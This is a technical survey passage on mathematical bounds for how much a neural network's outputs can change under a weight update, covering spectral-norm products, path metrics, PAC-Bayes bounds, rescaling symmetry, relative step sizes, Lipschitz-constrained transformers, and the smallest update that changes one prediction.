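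The proof requires only that the activation function map zero to zero and have a slope no greater than 1 in absolute value. It therefore covers tanh as well as ReLU, but not the sigmoid, which maps zero to 0.5. For GELU, whose slope reaches 1.129, the bound would need an extra factor of 1.129 for each hidden layer.

### The bound for the worked network

In the worked network, the input has length √2 and the three spectral norms are about 1.67, 10 and 10.05. Raising the bottom-right entry of W₁ by 0.2 changes the matrix by 12% of its spectral norm, which is within the limit of one third. Only one layer changes, so its norm cancels, and the direct product bound is √2 × 0.2 × 10 × 10.05, or about 28. The lemma multiplies this by e, which gives a bound of about 77, while the output actually changes by 10.

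Two things cause most of the gap between 10 and 28. The changed weight multiplies only one entry of the input, which is 1, while the bound uses the input's whole length, √2. The lower unit is also off for half of the step, which halves the shift. The two fixed layers add almost nothing to the gap, because W₂ stretches the lower unit's direction most and W₃ gives that direction nearly all its weight.

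Both bounds are much looser for the other update of 0.2, to the top-left entry. Both fixed layers multiply the resulting shift by 1, so the output moves by 0.2. But the spectral norms are the same, so the bounds are still 28 and 77, about 140 and 390 times the actual change.

### Depth and alignment

The product of the layers' spectral norms can grow exponentially with depth. If 32 layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. For inputs of length 1, the bound then guarantees that the output changes by at most 0.01 only if the relative changes of all the layers add up to less than 9 × 10⁻¹³. With spectral norms of 1.1 the product is only 21, and with 0.9 it is 0.03. As Neyshabur and colleagues point out, norms close to 1 avoid the exponential growth. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via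 Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, report that spectral norms in practice are as large as 2 or 3.

A network reaches the product only if each layer's most-stretched vector comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLU leaves that vector unchanged. For example, if each of 32 layers is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, the input (1, 0) produces the output (2³², 0), and ReLU has no effect. Raising the top-left entry of any one layer by 1% then changes the output by 43 million, which is exactly the direct product bound.

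If the diagonals instead alternate between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), all the spectral norms are still 2, so the bound is still 43 million. But the doublings and halvings cancel, so the output equals the input. Raising the first layer's top-left entry by 1% moves the output by 0.01.

Trained networks are usually closer to the second case, because most directions are not the most-stretched one. The root-mean-square stretch of a matrix over all directions is its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its number of inputs. For layers with H units, Nagarajan and Kolter give typical values of about √H for the Frobenius norm and about 2 for the spectral norm. The typical stretch is then about 1, half the largest. If every layer stretched a shift by this typical amount, the shift's length would stay about the same through all 32 layers, or shrink where ReLU removes part of it, while the bound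 would grow to 4.3 billion. This is only a rough guide, since training can align some directions across layers.

The product also allows for changes that ReLU cannot produce. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product of spectral norms arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, but says it can be overly conservative. The bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz nonlinear function, so it does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, which receive x and −x, and its output is the sum of their activations. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. With ReLU, only one unit is active at a time, so the output is |x| and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The constant would be 2 if the nonlinear function were the absolute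 value, because both units would then output |x|.

That paper concerns changes in a network's input, but its methods also apply when an update changes one layer. The resulting change in that layer's output is an input change for the layers above it, so any valid Lipschitz constant for those layers can replace the product of their norms. If the network's input is known, the measured norm of the changed layer's input can replace the product of the norms below it. Neither replacement requires the update to be small.

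Powers of a norm also appear in related theory. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how far a network's predictions move when one training example changes. Their guarantee requires a layer that is close to rank one, meaning that its outputs lie almost entirely along a single direction. It still contains a limit on the layers' norms raised to a power that grows with depth.

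### Adding up paths

Another way to avoid multiplying worst cases is to follow individual paths through the network. A path runs from one input to one output through one unit in each layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* proves that, if no weight changes sign, the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs is at most the sum of the absolute changes in all path values, multiplied by the largest absolute entry of the input or 1, whichever is larger.

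In the worked network, the bottom-right entry of W₁ rises from −1.1 to −0.9. The only path with a nonzero value through that entry also passes through two weights of 10, so the path's value rises from −110 to −90. The bound is 20, and the true change is 10. For the top-left update, the value of the only affected path rises from 1 to 1.2, and the bound of 0.2 is exact. The two updates can be told apart by their path values, but not by the spectral norms.

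This bound covers pooling and residual connections but not attention. The paper also proves that, for every architecture it covers, the bound is exact for some weights and some input. But in wide layers, adding absolute values can give a looser bound than using spectral norms, because it ignores cancellation between paths. A 100×100 matrix with perpendicular rows and entries of ±0.1 has a spectral norm of 1, but the absolute weights in each row add up to 10. In a chain of such layers, the total over paths grows tenfold with each layer, while the product of spectral norms stays at 1.

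### Jacobians measured on data

Nagarajan and Kolter replaced the products of norms with measurements of the layers' combined effect. For a given input, they use the Jacobian of each layer's pre-activations with respect to those of each earlier layer. If one layer stretches a direction and the next shrinks it, the Jacobian reflects both.

Their perturbation lemma covers random updates that add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The noise in one layer shifts each of its pre-activations by a random amount with standard deviation σ times the length of the incoming activation vector. A unit in a later layer combines these shifts through its row of the Jacobian, so its own shift has standard deviation σ times the activation's length times the row's length. The lemma adds these contributions over the layers, with an allowance for changes in the earlier activations,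 and multiplies the sum by a factor that makes the bound hold for all units at once. This factor is about 5 for 28 layers of 40 units and a failure probability of 1%.

They tested how these quantities grow with depth in networks with 40 units per layer, trained on images of handwritten digits. Apart from one term, the quantities built from measured Jacobians and activations were mostly between 1 and 100 and grew by a factor of 1.57 with each added layer. The corresponding term with the product of spectral norms reached between 1,000 and 100,000 and grew by a factor of 2.15 per layer. Over 20 additional layers, its growth factor would be about 540 times larger.

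The remaining term is the reciprocal of the smallest absolute pre-activation, and it appears because the Jacobian is reliable only while no unit switches. The theorem assumes that every pre-activation on the training data is far enough from zero to prevent switching. Nagarajan and Kolter call this assumption unrealistic, since a small proportion of pre-activations can be arbitrarily close to zero. This term made their complete bound orders of magnitude larger than the earlier ones at most of the depths they tried, although the bound was smaller than the earlier ones in a separate test with 28 layers. When they left out the half of the units in each layer with pre-activations closest to zero, the term fell to about 100, but the result was no longer a valid bound.

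The worked network shows why the assumption matters. At the original weights, the Jacobian of the output with respect to the first pre-activation is (1, 0), with length 1. If no unit switches, an update of 0.2 to W₁ can move the output by at most 1 × 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. This is close to the true change when the update is to the top-left entry. When the update is to the bottom-right entry, it is about 35 times too small, because the lower unit switches on. The theorem itself gives no finite bound for this network, since one pre-activation in the second layer is zero.

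| Change in output | Top-left +0.2 | Bottom-right +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.2 | 10 |
| Lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues | 77 | 77 |
| Direct product of spectral norms | 28 | 28 |
| Sum over paths | 0.2 | 20 |
| Jacobian, assuming no unit switches | 0.28 | 0.28 (not valid) |

Measured Jacobians also describe only the inputs they were measured on. Nagarajan and Kolter extend their conditions, one after another, from the training data to most new inputs from the same source, but not to every possible input or to inputs from a different source.

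The restriction to random updates also matters. In an H×H layer, an update aligned with both the incoming activation and one row of the Jacobian moves the corresponding output unit about H times as far as random noise of the same Frobenius norm typically does. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that factor is about 4,096, so resistance to noise is little evidence of resistance to an update that training produces to change the output.

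El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who study hardware faults, call the product of spectral norms loose because spectral norms are rarely below 1. They instead use first derivatives to estimate the mean and variance of the output error. Their estimate assumes that failures are rare, that layers are wide and neighbouring neurons in them behave alike, and that the function is smooth. They warn that the approximation fails for ReLU.

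### From weight changes to test error

Neyshabur and colleagues wanted to explain why networks with more weights than training examples still work on new data. They used PAC-Bayes, a method that gives a generalisation bound for a network with random noise in its weights. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error rate on new inputs, calculated from its training data and weights. The bound is tighter when the distribution of the noisy weights is closer to a distribution fixed before training, as measured by KL divergence. More noise makes this divergence smaller.

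For a chosen margin γ, the proof requires that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise moves every logit by less than γ/4 on all allowed inputs. The difference between any two logits then changes by less than γ/2, so the bound for the noisy network can be transferred to the original one. If each layer has at most h units, then with probability at least 1/2 the spectral norm of the noise in every layer is at most σ√(2h ln(4dh)). Substituting this into the lemma gives the largest σ that the proof can use.

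The result is that the error rate on new data exceeds the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ by no more than a term of order

√[(B² d² h ln(dh) · Π² · S + ln(dm/δ)) / (γ² m)].

Here Π is the product of the spectral norms, m is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the statement fails. S is the sum over the layers of each layer's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm.

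The lemma's looseness carries over to the bound because the formula contains Π², the square of the product of the spectral norms. For 32 layers of spectral norm 2, Π² is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If B and γ are equal, the training set would need more examples than that before the bound on the error rate fell below 100%. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier bound, which Dziugaite and Roy computed numerically, was much tighter. They also say that a revised bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is strictly better than theirs.

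### Uses and revisions in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have applied the same two steps to other kinds of error. They choose the noise with the lemma and then compute the KL divergence. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) restates the lemma in full and uses it to bound the spectral norm of a classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes one class for another. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) applies the two steps to the class on which a classifier is least robust. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses them to rank the confidence of language models that judge answers. The last two papers cite a newer result on random matrices but get the same limit on the noise, σ√(2h ln(4dh)). All three papers keep the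 product of norms in the lemma.

Yi and colleagues change the method more. Some directions affect the margin much more than others, and equal noise in all weights doesn't account for this. They introduce a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that multiplying the update by A gives a vector whose length is an upper limit on the change in every output. They then add less noise in the directions to which A assigns more sensitivity.

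Yi and colleagues' simplest choice of A gives every weight in a layer the same sensitivity, which they set using the 2017 lemma. The resulting bound drops a logarithmic factor in depth but contains h² where the original has h ln h. For a width h of 1,000, these terms are 1,000,000 and about 6,900. They acknowledge that their bound is looser for wide networks.

For residual networks, the bound replaces each spectral norm in the product with the norm plus 1, because the residual connection also passes the shift forward. The resulting factor still grows exponentially with depth, although the paper suggests that residual connections prevent exponential amplification. For 32 layers with spectral norm 2, the factor is 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, compared with 2³², or about 4.3 billion, without residual connections.

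The tightest general version by Yi and colleagues builds A from the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to a layer's weights. For a given input, a network with K outputs responds, to first order, to at most K directions of weight change, so K replaces h² in the bound. With 10 classes and a width of 1,000, K is 10 and h² is 1,000,000. Yi and colleagues restrict each version to networks whose response to weight changes is compatible with the chosen matrix. The network in the worked example does not satisfy this restriction, because its Jacobian is zero for the bottom-right entry of W₁.

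## Rescaled networks and relative step sizes

Every bound so far depends on the network's weights or activations as well as on the size of the update. A symmetry of ReLU networks makes this unavoidable.

### Different weights, same function

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c times ReLU(z), so multiplying all the weights of one layer by c and dividing those of the next layer by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues call the original and rescaled weights observationally equivalent in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017).

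A network with one input, one hidden ReLU unit and one output computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with weights (0.01, 100), although the two settings are about 99 apart in Euclidean distance. Both give an output of 1 for an input of 1. Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises that output to 1.1 × 1 = 1.1 in the first network and to 0.11 × 100 = 11 in the second.

In the earlier two-weight example, the second weight can be arbitrarily large, so no bound that uses only the size of Δθ can hold for all networks. Rescaling shows that no such bound can hold even among networks that compute the same function.

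Dinh and colleagues used this symmetry to criticise the explanation that networks work on new data because training ends at a flat minimum, a weight setting around which the training error changes little. They proved that rescaling a network with one hidden layer can make the curvature of the error at a minimum as large as desired without changing any prediction, unless all the second derivatives there are zero.

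Ordinary training steps do not correct for the scaling. At (1, 1), the gradient of the output with respect to the two weights is (1, 1). At (0.01, 100) it is (100, 0.01), so the smaller weight receives the larger step. Adding 0.01 times the gradient raises the first network's output to 1.02 and the second's to 101. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) also gives an example of two equivalent networks that compute very different functions after one gradient update.

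Two models can therefore pass the same tests and still respond differently to the same training step. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman et al., 2026) proves that tests of a model's current outputs cannot certify its behaviour after a further update.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero, has the same symmetry. GELU does not, but transformers contain other pairs of matrices that can be rescaled. In an attention layer, for instance, we can double the value matrix and halve the output matrix that follows it.

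Rescaling both networks to a standard form before comparing them removes the ambiguity. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* scales the incoming weights of each hidden unit to norm 1 and adjusts the next layer to compensate. Both original networks then have weights (1, 1). After the update, the standard forms are (1, 1.1) and (1, 11), which differ from (1, 1) by 0.1 and 10, exactly the changes in output. For larger networks, the paper bounds the output change by the largest difference between the standard forms, multiplied by a factor that grows with width, depth and the total over paths.

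### Deep relative trust

A simpler fix is to divide each layer's update by the size of that layer's weights, as the 2017 spectral-norm lemma does. In the example, an update of 0.1 is a relative change of 10% for one network and 1,000% for the other. If we raise the first weight by 10% in both networks, both output 1.1.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, developed this idea into a rule for choosing training steps. They start with a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. If a changes by a relative amount r₁ and b by r₂, the output changes by a relative amount of at most (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) − 1. For L layers the corresponding expression is

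(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) ⋯ (1 + r_L) − 1,

where r_l is the Frobenius norm of layer l's update divided by the Frobenius norm of its weights. Deep relative trust is the assumption that this expression limits the relative change in the gradient of the training loss. A theorem in the same paper gives a limit of similar form for the outputs, but with an additional factor.

For 32 layers that each change by 1%, the expression is 1.01³² − 1, or about 0.375. At 10% per layer it is 1.1³² − 1, or about 20. Making each layer's change ten times as large makes the limit more than fifty times as large, because the changes compound. Adding them would give 0.32 and 3.2.

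The direct product bound of the previous section contains the same expression, with spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms, and multiplies it by the length of the input and the product of the layers' norms. Deep relative trust leaves this product out by comparing the change with the actual output or gradient, which may be much smaller than the product, but this comparison requires strong assumptions.

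The theorem on outputs requires the nonlinear function to multiply the length of any vector, and the distance between any two vectors, by a factor between α and β. It also requires the largest singular value of each weight matrix and each update to be at most κ times the smallest. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. The theorem multiplies the expression by (βκ²/α)^L. For a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 and κ = 10, this factor is 10⁹⁶ over 32 layers.

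Plain ReLU does not meet the first condition, because it sends all negative numbers to zero, which would force α to be zero. Bernstein and colleagues set α and β to ½, reasoning that ReLU transmits half of its possible inputs, and set κ to 1. These values remove the extra factor. They describe the result as a model rather than a theorem.

The condition on singular values excludes many real cases. The theorem does not cover low-rank updates, because they leave some input direction unaffected and so have a singular value of zero. The proof also fails for a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because it always maps some input direction to zero. Any network that classifies 784-pixel images into 10 classes has such a layer.

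Without the condition, the expression can be far too small. For example, placing the two small networks side by side gives one network with two inputs and two outputs. Its first layer is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, and its second has entries 1 and 100. Adding 0.1 to the entry of 0.01 changes the first layer by about 10% of its Frobenius norm, so the expression gives 10%. But for the input (1, 1), the output moves from (1, 1) to (1, 11), a change of about seven times its original length. The expression fails here because dividing by the layer's norm corrects for rescaling the whole layer, but not for rescaling a single unit.

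Bernstein and colleagues tested the predicted growth on networks with 2 and 16 layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits. At ten points during training, they froze the weights and moved every layer along its gradient by the same relative amount. As the size of the move increased, the loss and the relative change in the first layer's gradient grew almost exponentially in the 16-layer network, but much less in the 2-layer network. This supports the predicted effect of depth for moves along the gradient, but does not establish a limit for every update.

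They also derived a step size from the model. If deep relative trust holds and each update points exactly against the gradient, the loss decreases whenever every layer's relative change is below 2^(1/L) − 1. This is 41% for 2 layers and 2.2% for 32. Their optimiser, Fromage, therefore gives every layer the same relative change at each step. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.)

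Fromage trained plain networks at least 50 layers deep, while the standard optimisers it was compared with failed above 25 layers. A relative change of 1% was also the best initial setting on four larger tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Fromage did not always give the best model. On the language task, its training perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 66.1, compared with 36.8 for the widely used optimiser Adam.

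### The spectral condition

The Frobenius norm was the wrong choice for wide layers. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, trace the error to the assumption that weight matrices and their updates have similar singular values. This assumption fails because a newly initialised matrix stretches many directions by comparable amounts, while a gradient update acts strongly on only a few.

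For a training step on one example, this follows from the form of the gradient. Let h be the activation entering the layer and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With learning rate η, the update is

ΔW = −η g hᵀ.

This matrix acts only on the part of an activation that lies along h. Applying it to h gives a shift of length η ‖g‖ ‖h‖², which equals ‖ΔW‖ ‖h‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm. The usual upper bound on the direct effect of an update is therefore exact for the example that produced the update.

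Consider a 4,096×4,096 layer whose weights and update both have a spectral norm of 1. The weights' singular values are all of similar size, so their Frobenius norm is about 64. The update has only one nonzero singular value, so its Frobenius norm is 1. Relative to the weights, the update's size is about 1.6% in the Frobenius norm but 100% in the spectral norm. For the example that produced the update, the direct shift is as long as the incoming activation. Yang and colleagues note that whether wide networks' weights "move only a negligible amount" depends on the measure used.

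Real training steps average over a batch of examples. Yang and colleagues measured such updates in networks with layers of 300 units, trained on small colour images from CIFAR-10. They calculated the effective number of directions in an update by dividing its squared Frobenius norm by its squared spectral norm. This number stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches. The updates also remained well aligned with the activations in the batch.

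Their goal was to keep training effective as networks become wider. They wanted the typical entry of each hidden activation, and its change during training, to neither vanish nor grow with width. The spectral condition achieves this by making the spectral norms of a layer's weights and of its update both proportional to

√(number of outputs / number of inputs).

The upper limit on the activation shift comes from the same three-term recursion as in the worked network. The lower limit holds only if the updates align with the activations and the three terms do not cancel.

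The condition describes growth with width and leaves out constant factors, including those that depend on depth, so it does not give a largest safe update for a particular network. The exact alignment also holds only for the example that produced the update. If another input's activation at that layer is perpendicular to h, the update has no direct effect on the layer's output for that input. For inputs in between, the spectral norm gives only an upper limit on the effect.

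### The modular norm

The spectral condition is simpler to write if we measure an activation vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its length divided by the square root of its number of entries. The RMS norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply this size. The condition then requires the RMS norms of the weights and the update to stay roughly constant as the width changes.

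Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, combine such norms from individual layers into one norm for a whole network. They treat every component as a module with three attributes besides its function:

- a norm for its weight updates
- a sensitivity, which limits how strongly it responds to changes in its input
- a mass, which sets its share of the total change

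A module is well-normed if, to first order, changing its weights moves its output by no more than the norm of the update, and changing its input moves its output by no more than its sensitivity times the size of the input change. Connecting two well-normed modules in sequence gives another well-normed module, whose sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities. Its norm is the larger of two terms, one for each module. Each term is the norm of that module's update divided by the module's share of the total mass, and the first module's term is also multiplied by the second module's sensitivity.

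Suppose both modules have equal mass, the second has a sensitivity of 5, and their updates have norms of 0.01 and 0.03. The combined norm is the larger of 5 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.10 and 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, which is 0.10. To first order, the output changes by at most 5 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.08, so the combined norm is a valid upper bound. The smaller update can have the larger effect because the second module can amplify the change it causes by up to 5 times.

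Large and colleagues also change the residual connections. With ordinary connections, each block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the constant of the whole network. In a network of L blocks, their connections instead add (L − 1)/L of a block's input to 1/L of its output, so the constant stays at 1 for any depth.

They prove that, with these connections, a bound on the second derivatives is also independent of depth, so the error of the first-order estimate is at most a multiple of the squared modular norm of the update. The result requires smooth functions, which excludes ReLU because its derivative jumps at zero. In the worked network, that jump is why the first-order estimate was 0 when the output changed by 10.

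In experiments, Large and colleagues rescaled each layer's update to a set size in the modular norm. This let them choose a learning rate on a small model and use it on wider and deeper ones. The method worked for small GPT-style language models and for image classifiers, using both Adam and gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. But linear layers are well-normed only while the spectral norm of their weights stays below a limit. The researchers enforced this limit only at the start of training, so the guarantees could stop holding as the weights grew.

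### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz constants

Newhouse and colleagues, whose 145-million-parameter transformer appeared in the worked-network section, enforced such a limit throughout training. They relied mainly on Muon, an optimiser that gives each matrix update a known spectral norm. Bernstein and Newhouse's *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* derives the methods behind Muon from the modular norm.

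If the size of the updates is known, ordinary weight decay strictly limits the spectral norm of the weights. Suppose each step shrinks the weights by a fraction λη and then adds an update with spectral norm at most η. If the weights have a norm of 1/λ, the shrinking removes η and the update adds back at most η, so the norm cannot rise above 1/λ. Adam's updates have no such fixed norm. Newhouse and colleagues also tried stricter methods, such as dividing a matrix by its spectral norm or reducing only the singular values above a chosen cap.

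The table gives their Lipschitz bounds and accuracies. For text, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and it is not comparable between data sets. The weight cap is the largest RMS norm allowed for each constrained matrix.

| Model and data | Weight cap and method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, CIFAR-10 | Soft cap on singular values | 15.2 | 45% |
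| Same task, AdamW with weight decay | No enforced cap | 7,618.8 | 45% |
| 2-million-parameter transformer, Shakespeare | About 2 | Below 2 | 60% |
| 145-million-parameter transformer, internet text | 1, dividing by the norm | 10 | 21.2% |
| Same | 8, hard cap on singular values | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% |
| Same | 8, soft cap on singular values | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Same | 8, dividing by the norm | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
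| Same | 16, dividing by the norm | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unmodified baseline, internet text | None | None | 39.4% |

The last constrained model needed 2.8 billion training tokens, four times as many as the baseline. When Newhouse and colleagues removed the weight limits but kept their architectural changes, training diverged.

They also tested LipsFormer, an earlier design, which reached 30.1% accuracy with a bound of 10¹³⁰. LipsFormer replaces layer normalisation, dot-product attention and ordinary residual connections with Lipschitz versions, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes, but it does not limit the weight matrices during training.

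The bounds increase so sharply because the averaged residual connections keep the constant at 1 only while the RMS size of activations is at most 1. With larger weight caps, activations may exceed this size, and attention becomes more sensitive as they grow. The worst-case sensitivities then multiply from layer to layer.

These constants limit the effect of changes in a model's input, and they also matter for weight updates. Suppose an update changes one matrix whose input has an RMS size of at most 1, and the layers above it have Lipschitz constant K. An update with RMS norm ε then moves the output by at most Kε. If K is 10, an update of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.1 in RMS size. If K is 10²⁶⁴, the same guarantee requires an update of at most 10⁻²⁶⁵, which is far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

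Later work also controls norms during training but still multiplies them across layers. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that Muon with weight decay keeps each layer's spectral norm below a fixed limit, approximately 1/λ unless the initial norm was larger. The paper multiplies these limits to bound how far an input change can move the margin. For λ = 0.1 and 12 layers, the product is at least 10¹².

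*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) fixes the spectral norm of each hidden matrix at R and that of each update at ηR, so the relative change per step is η. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies a similar limit to models that store each weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Over 8,000 training steps of a 94-million-parameter transformer, the size of the updates to one attention matrix and the resulting changes in activations grew explosively with AdamW but stayed bounded with the limit.

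A stricter approach fixes all the singular values of a matrix at 1, so that it stretches no direction more than another. *Modular Manifolds* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, combines this constraint with Muon. In the only experiment, a very small one on CIFAR-10, the method was more accurate than AdamW but slower per step.

*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) tested constraints of this kind in GPT-2 pretraining. The best result came from fixing the singular values in the attention layers and using a constraint called DGram in the other main layers. Swapping the two constraints, or using DGram everywhere, made training diverge, so constraining the weights does not by itself ensure stable training.

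### Stable steps and preserved behaviour

Relative limits are useful for training because they prevent one layer from changing much faster than the others and often allow a step size chosen on a small model to work on a larger one. But training is supposed to change the outputs. The spectral condition requires hidden activations to change substantially, so meeting it is no evidence that an update preserves a model's behaviour.

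Even when the expression from deep relative trust is accurate, it cannot guarantee that a stable step leaves the network's chosen answer unchanged. Suppose two logits are 10 and 9, which form a vector of length about 13.5. If 32 layers each change by 1% and the expression holds for the outputs, the logits may move by 37.5% of that length, or about 5.0. A move of about 0.71 can reverse their order. Only a limit on changes in the outputs themselves, of the kind used in some reinforcement learning, constrains the behaviour directly.

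Limits on single steps also add up. If each step can change a matrix by up to 1% of its spectral norm, 200 steps can change it by up to 200%. This is the distance between a matrix W and −W, so the step limit alone no longer rules out reversing the sign of every weight in the layer.

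## The smallest weight change that alters one prediction

The bounds so far limit how far the outputs can move under a weight update of a given size. Evans and Tanner instead choose a new output for a given input and ask how small an update can produce it. No update below that minimum size can cause the change.

### One layer and one input

Suppose only one layer changes. For the given input, it receives the activation h and computes the pre-activation z = Wh. The calculation has two steps:

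1. Find a pre-activation z* that the fixed layers above turn into the chosen logits. The required shift is d = z* − z.
2. Find the smallest ΔW for which ΔW h = d.

The solution to the second step is

ΔW = d hᵀ / ‖h‖².

Multiplying this matrix by h gives d, because hᵀh = ‖h‖². The matrix has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms both equal ‖d‖/‖h‖. No smaller update works in either norm, because any ΔW with ΔW h = d has a spectral norm of at least ‖d‖/‖h‖, and the Frobenius norm is never less than the spectral norm.

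The smallest update has the same form as a gradient step on a single example, since both act only along the incoming activation h. The update is small when h has a large norm, or when the fixed layers amplify the shift d, so that a short d is enough to change the prediction.

In the worked network, raising one entry of W₁ by 0.2 changed the output from 1 to 11. The smallest update to W₁ with the same effect has a norm of about 0.2/√2, or 0.141. Because both inputs are 1, this update splits the increase equally between the two entries of the lower row, raising each by about 0.1.

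### The last layer

The last layer has no layers above it, so d is simply the change in the logits. The shortest shift that removes a margin m lowers the chosen logit by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. Its length is m/√2, so the smallest update has norm

m / (√2 ‖h‖).

For a margin of 5 and an activation of length 50, this is 5/70.7, or about 0.07. At exactly this size the two logits are tied, and a slightly larger update changes the prediction. If only the chosen class's weights change, the update must have norm 0.1 to produce the tie.

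If the layer has 4,096 inputs, the smallest update changes the 8,192 weights in two rows of the matrix, typically by about 0.0008 each.

A limit on the activation's length extends this result to many inputs. For example, if RMSNorm with γ = 1 comes just before the last layer, a 4,096-entry activation has length at most 64. An update to the last matrix with norm below 5/(√2 × 64), about 0.055, then cannot change the prediction on any prompt where the margin is at least 5.

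### Several inputs at once

For several inputs, let the columns of a matrix R be their activations and the columns of D the required shifts. The update must satisfy ΔW R = D, and Evans and Tanner prove that the smallest solution is

ΔW = D R⁺.

Here R⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to every matrix. For a single activation h, R⁺ is hᵀ/‖h‖², which gives the earlier formula.

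The proof uses the fact that any other solution has the form D R⁺ + Q, where QR = 0. Every row of D R⁺ is a linear combination of the activations in R, and every row of Q is perpendicular to those activations. The squared Frobenius norm of the solution is therefore the sum of the squared norms of D R⁺ and Q, which is smallest when Q is zero.

A column of zeros in D keeps the layer's output unchanged for the corresponding input, but this can require a much larger update. For example, suppose a layer has one output, and two inputs to the network produce the activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) at that layer. The smallest update that raises the output for the first input by 1 is (1, 0), with norm 1, but it also raises the output for the second input by 1. Keeping the second output unchanged requires the update (1, −10), with norm about 10, because the two activations differ by only 0.1 in one entry.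 Evans and Tanner also give a version for targets that don't depend on such small differences.

Sometimes no exact solution exists, for instance when two inputs with the same activation require different shifts. The formula then gives a least-squares fit to the required shifts. When an exact solution exists, the rank of the smallest update is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change.

A convolutional layer, common in image classifiers, applies the same weights to many small patches of an image. Each patch contributes a column to R, so the smallest update may have rank above one even for one image.

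### Layers that cannot be inverted

We find z* by working backwards from the logits. The theorem assumes that the fixed layers above are locally invertible, so each logit vector near the original one comes from exactly one pre-activation near z. The chosen logits must also lie within the range where this holds.

Leaky ReLU and tanh can be inverted entry by entry, but the matrices between them may not be invertible. A classifier's hidden layers usually have more units than there are classes, so many pre-activations give the same logits. Evans and Tanner consider it enough that at least one suitable z* exists. But for one input, the formula gives the true minimum only if z* is the closest suitable point to z. For example, suppose the output is 3u + 4v and must rise by 5. The shortest shift in (u, v) is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, while changing u alone requires a shift of about 1.67.

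ReLU causes no difficulty if all its inputs are positive both before and after the shift, because it leaves positive inputs unchanged. If some entries are negative, one can still choose a pre-activation that produces the target, although more than one does.

Evans and Tanner treat pooling in a similar way. A pooling layer replaces a group of activations with their maximum or average, and they suggest setting every member of the group to the target value. For average pooling of (0, 0, 2, 2) with a target of 2, this gives the shift (2, 2, 0, 0), with length 2.83. Raising every entry by 1 also reaches the target, with a shift of length 2.

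These choices give updates that change the prediction, so their norms are upper bounds on the smallest norm needed. A smaller update might also change it.

For language models, Evans and Tanner replace the inverse with the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian at the original weights. In Phi-2, which has 32 transformer blocks, later layers such as layer 30 were more sensitive than earlier ones by this estimate. They describe the method as a tool for sensitivity analysis "rather than a formal certificate".

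### The bound from the margin and a Lipschitz constant

A second theorem gives a lower limit on the update without inverting anything. The answer can change only if the logit vector moves by at least m/√2, the length of the shortest shift that removes the margin. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the logits with respect to the weights for this input, the logits move by at most L‖Δθ‖. Any update that changes the answer must therefore satisfy

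‖Δθ‖ ≥ m / (√2 L).

In the last layer, L is ‖h‖, so this bound equals the exact minimum. In an earlier layer, the bound equals the minimum only if the required change in the logits lies in the direction that the fixed layers amplify most. Otherwise the bound is lower.

Evans and Tanner prove the theorem for a family of norms. If we measure both the update and the logit shift by their largest entry, √2 becomes 2. With these norms, the last-layer case is the earlier bound of Tsai and colleagues.

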